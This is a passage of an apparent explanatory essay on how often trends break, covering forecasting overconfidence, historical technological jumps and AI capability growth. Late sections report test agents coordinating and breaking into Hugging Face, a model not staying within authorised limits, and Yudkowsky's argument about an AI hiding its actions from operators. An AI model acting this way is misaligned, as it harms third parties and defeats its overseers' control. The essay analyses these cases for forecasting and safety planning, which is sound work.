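Large errors of this kind are common. In *Not Normal* (2017), the physicist David Bailey analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, mostly from medicine and physics. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as they would be under a normal distribution. The errors were often close to a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. This is a problem for Gelman's second step, because under a Cauchy distribution a range three times as wide as the 50% range covers about 80% of outcomes, not 95%.

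Alexander Shlyakhter, Daniel Kammen and colleagues made similar comparisons for population and energy projections in the 1990s. They found that large errors were much more common than the forecasters' ranges implied, and that their frequency fell roughly exponentially with size. They proposed using a field's past errors to decide how much to widen its new ranges. The more slowly the frequency falls, the wider the ranges have to be. If the chance of an error larger than *x* stated standard deviations is e^(−*x*/*s*), a nominal 95% range has to be about 1.5 times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes when *s* = 1, and about 4.6 times as wide when *s* = 3.

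Overconfidence is harder to measure in projections than in physical constants because forecasters often publish a high and a low variant without saying how likely the truth is to lie between them. Researchers therefore have to choose a probability before they can call the range too narrow. Past errors also can't guarantee the right factor for widening future ranges, because the next break in a trend may be larger than any in the record.

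### Pressure from institutions

Organisations can make overconfidence worse. A forecasting team usually starts from its previous forecast or an official baseline, which can lead to assumption drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions. The physicist Richard Feynman described a similar process in a 1974 speech at Caltech. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and Feynman said that later results rose only gradually because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their value was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates how even honest checking can preserve an old number when people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones.

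Pressure for consensus may have a similar effect, since a group that must publish a single forecast tends to drop its members' more unusual views. Agreement between groups can also mislead. If a dozen institutes all predict growth of about 2% because they use the same forecast of world trade, the small spread between their predictions is a poor measure of how wrong they could be. The near-identical private and official forecasts of recessions could result from pressure to agree, or from forecasters independently reading the same data.

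In a 2000 study of stock analysts' careers, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after accounting for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones did. But David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found in 1999 that economic forecasters in the businesses with most to gain from publicity tended to depart furthest from the consensus. So incentives can also push forecasters to predict unlikely breaks in a trend.

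### Seeing breaks that aren't there

People also mistake random variation for a change in the trend. If each year's figure is equally likely to fall above or below a perfectly stable trend, ten years of data have a 46% chance of containing a run of at least four years on the same side, which can easily look like a new trend.

Cade Massey and George Wu studied underreaction and overreaction to change in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Their participants watched a series of coloured balls and estimated the chance that the source of the balls had switched. They knew how often switches happened and how clearly the colours distinguished the two sources, but gave this information too little weight. They tended to react too little when switches were common and the evidence was clear, and too much when switches were rare and the evidence was noisy. A forecaster with the same habits would miss real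 breaks in an unstable field and see false ones in a stable field with noisy data.

A chart's scale can also reverse the usual bias. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated future growth when it was charted on a linear scale but overestimated it on a logarithmic scale, which METR uses for its time horizons. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) also found strong underestimation on linear scales, but nearly correct predictions on logarithmic ones.

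Vivid scenarios can make a break in a trend seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the typical estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story more convincing.

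In fault-tree experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, people judged a cause of failure to be more important when its branch was split into two. A forecaster who lists several versions of one possible breakthrough and groups everything else under "other" can therefore overestimate the chance of that breakthrough and underestimate the chance that an unlisted cause will break the trend.

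## How often do technological trends hold, and how often do they jump?

To judge whether forecasters worry too little or too much about breaks in a trend, we need to know how often trends break. Some researchers have checked how well past trends would have predicted the later costs of technologies, and others have searched history for sudden jumps.

### Falling costs as a random walk

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a more general version, in which each technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage every year, but that percentage differs between technologies.

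In the model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive than expected this year, the expected price in every later year is also 10% higher. A straight line fitted to the same data would instead imply that the price soon returns to the line.

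To make a forecast, they start from the latest cost and continue its average yearly change over the last *m* years. The variance of the error *τ* years ahead is then

*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The *τ* comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. With five past changes to go on, the variance is 1.2*σ*² one year ahead and 30*σ*² ten years ahead, two thirds of it from misjudged drift. With 30 past changes, the ten-year figure falls to about 13*σ*².

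Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from each point in the past, using only the five yearly changes before it, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to a link between successive shocks, so that costs tend to fall faster or slower than the trend for several years in a row. With that link included, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they could test. If trends had often changed pace, the older data would have been misleading and a short record would have worked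 better. Farmer and Lafond conclude that structural breaks happen but are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting.

The test probably overstates how reliable trends are. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether its cost was falling, which no forecaster could have done at the time. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was among the 13 technologies they left out. They also chose the strength of the correlation between shocks to fit the forecast errors. The correlation they measured directly in the cost records was too weak to explain errors that large, so changes in drift may account for some of the difference.

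Even a trend that holds leaves a lot of uncertainty. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Continuing the trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, but Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% range of roughly 2 cents to $1.20. They estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The same calculation gives about 1% if shocks in different years are assumed to be independent.

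Using Wright's law instead of Moore's law would not have avoided the large forecasting errors. Wright's law relates a technology's cost to the total number of units ever produced, whereas Moore's law relates it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that when a Moore's law forecast was far off, the Wright's law forecast was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

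### The case for conservative forecasts

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) argue in *Golden rule of forecasting* that forecasts should be conservative, meaning consistent with what people already know about the situation and about forecasting methods. They turned this principle into 28 guidelines and found 105 papers with experiments that tested at least one of them. The results supported the guidelines in 102.

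When a series is variable or unstable, one guideline is to damp the trend, which means predicting less change than a full extrapolation would. Damping reduced forecast errors by an average of 12% across eight papers and improved accuracy in all but one. Another guideline is to use the longest relevant record, because a forecaster who can choose the starting year can strongly influence the forecast. For example, one model predicted rising fertility from five years of data and falling fertility from 30.

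A conservative forecast can predict a large change when existing knowledge points to one. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues abandoned their initial definition of conservatism as predicting less change. Moore's law had held for half a century and its causes seemed likely to persist, so they would not have damped it. They also advise against damping when an important new cause is about to strengthen a trend. To use these exceptions, a forecaster has to know whether a trend's causes are changing, which is the hardest part of predicting a break.

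Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept the main ideas but say the rule suits the average situation and should not be applied automatically. The evidence also concerns single-figure forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues said in their 2014 draft of *Golden Rule of Forecasting* that they had not addressed uncertainty, and the commentary *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015) calls for more work on probabilities and ranges. A method that reduces the usual error by 12% can still do badly when a trend jumps. For example, if a growing quantity suddenly jumps upwards, a damped forecast misses by more than an undamped one.

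### Ten events that each beat a century of progress

AI Impacts looked for jumps directly by collecting about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been sudden. It mostly investigated the cases that looked likely to be sudden, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as ship size, bridge spans and explosives.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of past progress, 39 of them worth at least a hundred. Most were in trends so noisy or patchy that a jump of that size was not clearly surprising. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

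| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
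| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

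Some of these jumps depend on a narrow choice of measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, compared with about one mile for the previous record in AI Impacts' data. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one because it was too inaccurate for anything except frightening a city.

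Steady progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which was roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If the plane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes could not cross it until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks people watching the trends could have foreseen the jump from missiles in the same way, because rockets were improving faster than planes and needed a very high speed to cross an ocean at all.

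Explosives and chess programs are at opposite extremes of how abruptly technology improves. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. By contrast, the best chess program's rating never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Progress was so steady that Grace singles out a 2008 rating for being just four years ahead of the trend.

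Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, received a sudden and enormous investment, and relied on a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. Chess ratings measure how well a program plays, which is what its makers are trying to improve. Among AI Impacts' other trends, features that were not the main point of a technology also jumped more often than measures of its overall performance. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years' progress or more, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. But chess was one of only two AI trends in the investigation. The other, image recognition, also had no such jump, though it had only two years of earlier data.

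A jump may also be a sign that the pace is changing. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise the expected growth rate as well as the level. But there are clear exceptions. Apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and no structure was more than 20% taller than the tallest pyramid until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

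### A survey of 50 technologies

AI Impacts' 32% rate of large, robust jumps can't be applied to technologies in general because of how the group chose its trends. In 2020 the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged each one himself, mostly after reading its Wikipedia entry. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not.

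Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24% of the list. He guessed that closer investigation would show about a third of these to be large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That would be four technologies, or 8% of the list.

A researcher at AI Impacts pointed out that Sempere's list mixed broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms, and that a broad field has more places where a jump can occur. Sempere then separated the two and found big jumps in 24% of each group, but medium-sized jumps in 29% of the broad fields and 10% of the narrow ones.

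Researchers also disagreed about what should count as the trend. Petroleum use grew suddenly, but people already had other fuels, so their ability to heat a home may have improved smoothly. Sempere counted printing as a big discontinuity. AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but it did not find a robust jump.

A more basic objection was that almost any development looks continuous to a historian with enough records. On this view, researchers should ask whether a change came too fast for the people it affected to respond. That is a better question for planning, but researchers can't answer it from the technology's record alone, because the answer also depends on how quickly those people could notice and act.

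### From a yearly rate to a probability

AI Impacts' trends had an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps a year each. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that a single trend jumps within ten years is

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

For 50 independent trends, the probability that at least one jumps within ten years is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

A forecaster who assumes that a single trend won't jump will usually be right, but an organisation that assumes this about all 50 trends its plans depend on will probably be wrong about at least one before long.

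These results are very sensitive to the yearly rate. The rate of 0.001, or 0.1%, is the average of the trends' individual rates. When AI Impacts pooled all the years it had studied, the rate was only about 0.02%, because the pool includes thousands of early years with poor data. Sempere got a much higher rate for technologies that had a big jump. Excluding printing, they took an average of 88 years to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He rounded this to 1% a year.

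| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | One trend jumps within ten years | At least one of 50 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | AI Impacts, average across trends | 1% | 39% |
| 1% | Sempere, only technologies with a big jump | 10% | 99% |

The 1% rate is too high for an arbitrary technology because it excludes technologies that never jumped. Sempere corrected for this by multiplying the rate by about 10%, his estimate of the chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at all, which gives 0.1%. This matches AI Impacts' average but only weakly confirms it, because the result relies on his guess that a third of the big jumps would qualify.

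The way AI Impacts selected trends could have greatly inflated the share it found with large jumps. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, a true share of 2%. Researchers who follow up promising suggestions might find 12 of those 20 and 26 of the other 980. They would report that 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large jump.

AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a "loose upper bound" on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. The bound is loose partly because short or patchy records could have hidden other jumps. It also applies to the average trend, not to each one. In 1940, a physicist who knew about nuclear fission had good reason to think the chance of a jump in explosives in the next year was above 0.1%. Someone with specific reasons to expect a jump in AI capability could likewise justify a higher figure than the historical average.

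The 50 trends are unlikely to be independent either. The *Great Eastern* caused a jump in two measures of ship size and later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set records for carrying both passengers and weapons. If the 50 trends formed ten groups of five, and the trends in each group always jumped together, the chance of at least one jump in ten years would fall from 39% to about 10%, but at least five trends would jump whenever one did. The expected number of trends that jump is 0.5 in both cases. The grouped trends may be more dangerous for an organisation that could cope with one failed assumption but not five.

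Farmer and Lafond's smooth cost trends are consistent with AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 large jumps a year. The 53 records they used contain about 1,000 years of data in total, so at that rate the expected number of large jumps is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. Forecasters still have to estimate the chance of a jump separately, because Farmer and Lafond's model describes how far a trend usually varies. For a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year, their data suggest that a typical yearly shock is worth just under one year of progress. A sudden gain of ten years' progress would be a shock of about ten standard deviations, which is practically impossible if shocks follow a bell curve.

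### Measuring AI in months ahead of trend

AI Impacts' measure works badly for a field that moves as fast as AI. Suppose the time horizon of the best AI models doubles every four months, which is close to METR's 131-day trend for models since 2023. A 100-year jump would then equal 300 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Even AI Impacts' lowest threshold of ten years would take 30 doublings, a factor of about a billion. If the best model had a horizon of 12 hours, the next model would have to handle tasks that take a person more than a million years.

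Nuclear weapons made the best explosives about 2,250 times as powerful, or about eleven doublings. If a quantity that doubled every four months made the same leap, it would be less than four years ahead of its trend, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. So the historical rate of 0.1% a year is the frequency of a kind of jump that could hardly happen in AI, and it doesn't measure how often smaller jumps happen.

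Months ahead of trend is a more useful unit:

months ahead = doubling time in months × log₂(actual value ÷ value predicted by the trend)

If a model has a horizon of 96 hours when the trend predicted 24, it is two doublings ahead, or eight months at a four-month doubling time. Planners can compare that with the time they need to respond. Suppose a company needs six months to test and install a safeguard, and plans to finish on the date the trend predicts for the model. If the model arrives eight months early, the work is not due to begin for another two months. Even if the company starts at once, it will be unprotected for six months.

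Whether a model looks early or late still depends on the trend used for comparison. When METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model was about 13 months ahead of the old trend of doubling every seven months, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was about four months ahead of the trend since 2023 and one month behind the trend since 2024. Forecasters therefore have to choose the trend before they see the new result, or they can make almost any model look early or late. Measurement error also limits what they can detect. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor-of-two uncertainty in its measurement amounts to four months in either direction.

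Smaller surprises, measured in months of progress, are not rare. For the five technologies that improved fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data (DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes), the standard deviation of yearly shocks equaled about six to twelve months of progress. If the standard deviation for AI were nine months, the best models would be at least six months ahead of trend after one year about 25% of the time, even with no change in the underlying trend. This figure is only a rough guide, because an AI measure that doubles every four months grows more than twice as fast as any of these technologies improved. But a plan that fails whenever progress arrives six months early could fail often without any structural break.

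## How can AI capability or harm jump while its inputs grow smoothly?

A plan can fail even when AI progress follows the predicted trend. A trend usually describes an input, such as computing power, or an average score over many tests, but a planner needs to know whether a system can finish a particular job and who can use it for that.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If an AI system gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*^50. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% raises its success rate from 0.5% to 60%.

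| Mistakes per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 73% |

The mistake rate halves from each row to the next, a smooth exponential improvement. But someone who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no successes at first, and then a rise in the success rate from 8% to 53% in two halvings. Small samples make the rise look even more sudden. With 20 attempts at the 10% mistake rate, there is a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

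An agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) can also improve by learning to notice and repair its mistakes. If it makes mistakes in 10% of steps and repairs none of them, it completes a 50-step task without error about 0.5% of the time. If it learns to repair nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 1% and its success rate rises to about 60%, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. Uneven difficulty can instead limit success. If half of all tasks contain one step that the system can't do, its success rate can't pass 50%, however reliable it becomes at everything else.

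### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same calculation explains much of the debate about "emergent" abilities in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they documented more than 100 examples. One was the ability to do arithmetic after seeing a few worked examples. It appeared at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and smaller models did little better than guessing.

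Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can jump while the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) improves smoothly. For a sum with a five-digit answer, if a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

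Later work has not settled the matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested, while the 2025 review treats sharp and gradual transitions as fundamentally different kinds of emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes both patterns in OpenAI's GPT-3. Its training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly with scale, but its performance in arithmetic and translation rose abruptly.

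Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some studies call an ability emergent only because nobody trained the model for it, which doesn't require a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if developers had built only large models, nobody would know which abilities small ones lacked. So a count of emergent abilities is a poor guide to how often AI capability jumps.

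Schaeffer's objection helps forecasters, because they can extrapolate a smooth measure, but it doesn't make the effects any smoother. A program with one wrong line may not run, even if a measure that gives partial credit scores it at 99%. To predict when the program will work, a forecaster also has to know how many things must go right at once, and usually learns that only after the first success.

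### One model, two scores on the same test

A model's performance also depends on the software around it, or harness, which controls the model's input and memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories instead of dropping them.

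| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better at the lowest effort with better memory than at the highest effort without it. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had already found the same weakness with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

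Software explains only part of Astra's progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the score still rose by about 55 points, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, and ARC Prize considers Astra a step change. ARC Prize also says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and it doesn't claim that Astra can learn any skill a human can.

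OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, already used both settings when it tested Sol. Its customers therefore gained nothing on the day the score tripled, and the jump was only in outsiders' knowledge of the model. But a weak harness can mislead a developer testing for a dangerous ability. The developer may conclude that the model lacks the ability, when a customer with better software could bring it out without retraining the model.

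### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress could accelerate with no extra staff or computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when that would happen.

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally able model. In the simplest case,

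yearly growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*E* − 1)

where *k* is a constant and *E* is the percentage by which the yearly gain in *A* rises when *A* is 1% higher. If *E* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and progress fizzles out unless other inputs grow. If *E* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, progress accelerates by itself. At *E* = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took a year, *A* would become infinite in less than eight years. That can't happen, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect limits to bend such a curve into an S shape long before then. But nobody knows where the bend would come.

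Two effects add up to *E*:

*E* = *a* + *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. In traditional industries its equivalent is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The product *b* × *c* is the feedback through AI, where *b* is the effect of AI ability on discovery and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI ability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the reported increase works out to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

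The fourfold figure is probably too high, because engineers were judging their own work. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling works out to only about 4% per point. But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent figure would be at the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 6 times a year for efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 10 times. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9% at the sixfold rate and 7% at the tenfold rate, and the engineers' figure would meet or pass it. If research effort is growing faster than assumed, the threshold rises again. So the calculation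 shows what companies need to measure, but it's weak evidence that no acceleration has begun.

The feedback seems to be getting stronger. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though the ratings came from Anthropic's own models.

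However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining process. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires each system to help produce a successor that is better at making the next improvement, and these gains to continue from one system to the next.

Feedback could also produce a spurt that soon ends. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by only 50%, so almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. AI might also become very good at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as speeding up code, without improving as much at messier work. In a note for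 METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors said they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Access, copies and coordination

Harm can jump without any change in the best model, because a company can give millions of people access to it within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced immediate access for some organisations, and access for every paying ChatGPT user and several cloud services over the following days. Access inside a company can also matter. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from roughly $150 in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to Astra.

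Running more copies also raises the odds of success. If 200 copies of the system that completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time try it independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. This works only if failed attempts use few resources and don't alert anyone, as when an attacker looks for a weakness in software they have already downloaded. Copies of one model may also fail for the same reason, and then running 200 adds little over running one.

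Falling prices make more copies of an AI system affordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Although the price falls smoothly, a group with $250,000 to spend would suddenly be able to afford the job after about six years. Demand for larger models could slow this down, especially in contests such as computer security, where attackers and defenders both want the strongest system.

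Copies can also work together in ways that tests of a single copy would miss. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's investigation found that they had exchanged messages and that hundreds had joined the attack. Coordination can therefore arise without anyone planning it, though it is unclear how much it added here, since a few agents might have succeeded alone.

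### Breaks that slow AI down

Trends can also break downwards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

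A pause in progress shifts the trend to a lower level if growth later resumes at its old pace. If a time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week stop would leave it about 8% below the old trend, which is less than the measurement error. A six-month stop would leave it about 65% below. Withholding a release is different because the company may keep improving the model privately. Outsiders would then see progress stop and later jump when the company released the model, even though its capability had grown at the usual pace.

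Shortages of money, power or chips are more likely to change the growth rate. Genewein and colleagues calculate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year and doubles every 3.4 months. If investment stopped rising but the other factors held, it would grow 4.5-fold a year and double every 5.5 months.

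The slowdown could be much worse if better algorithms work only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues give what they call an extreme example, in which a model's ability equals its computing power multiplied by the smaller of its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency. With computing power fixed at 100 units, ability could never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms became. They do, however, consider the evidence conclusive that algorithmic progress has so far favoured large models.

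Political resistance is already affecting construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. Cancelled projects may move elsewhere, so these figures don't measure how much computing power the industry has lost. Cunningham and colleagues add that the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, after its earlier hands-off approach, makes regulatory barriers more likely to matter. Even small legal delays to new models could slow revenue and therefore investment in the next ones.

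### Christiano and Yudkowsky on abrupt change

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Paul Christiano debated at length how much warning such changes would give (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano expects very fast but continuous progress. His test is whether world output will double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay near its usual course until an AI system changes the world abruptly.

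| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems before the most powerful ones | Useful enough to transform the world | Present, but with much less effect |
| AI research | AI doubles its speed, then doubles it again after perhaps six months | A system may pass a threshold and quickly improve itself |
| World economy | Grows very fast beforehand | Grows at about its usual rate beforehand |

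Christiano argues mainly that developers improve what they can sell. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI should be almost as useful, so somebody will build and profit from it first. He expects sudden gains mostly in neglected fields, where one well-funded team can overtake everyone, and thinks AI will be too heavily funded for that. This fits AI Impacts' finding that a technology's overall performance jumps less often than its secondary features do.

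Yudkowsky replies that a system can have 95% of the technology and almost none of the effect. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that almost did, but the predecessor came only an hour earlier and produced no useful power. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that AI developers are selecting for usefulness, whereas evolution wasn't. Yudkowsky accepts the difference but thinks the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once.

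His argument about concealment describes how harm could jump after a slight gain in ability. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it, but an AI that could hide everything would not have that reason. Its behaviour could then change completely, and its earlier good conduct would be no evidence of safety. This assumes that the AI has goals its operators would oppose and can estimate its chances of getting caught.

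Events since 2021 fit parts of both views. Coding assistants have steadily become more useful and investment has soared, as Christiano predicted. But in a survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI's economic effects small. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because the rapid growth Christiano predicted could still come later, and Yudkowsky never denied that useful but weaker systems would come first.

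Their one concrete bet doesn't settle the question either. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that an experimental model had reached that standard under the same rules as human contestants. Commenters disagreed about whether this met the terms of the bet. If it did, then under Christiano's proposed scoring, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. But Christiano also thought it reasonable to update much less, since neither had studied the question carefully. The bet also tested how soon AI would reach one standard, which a smooth but faster trend could have reached too.

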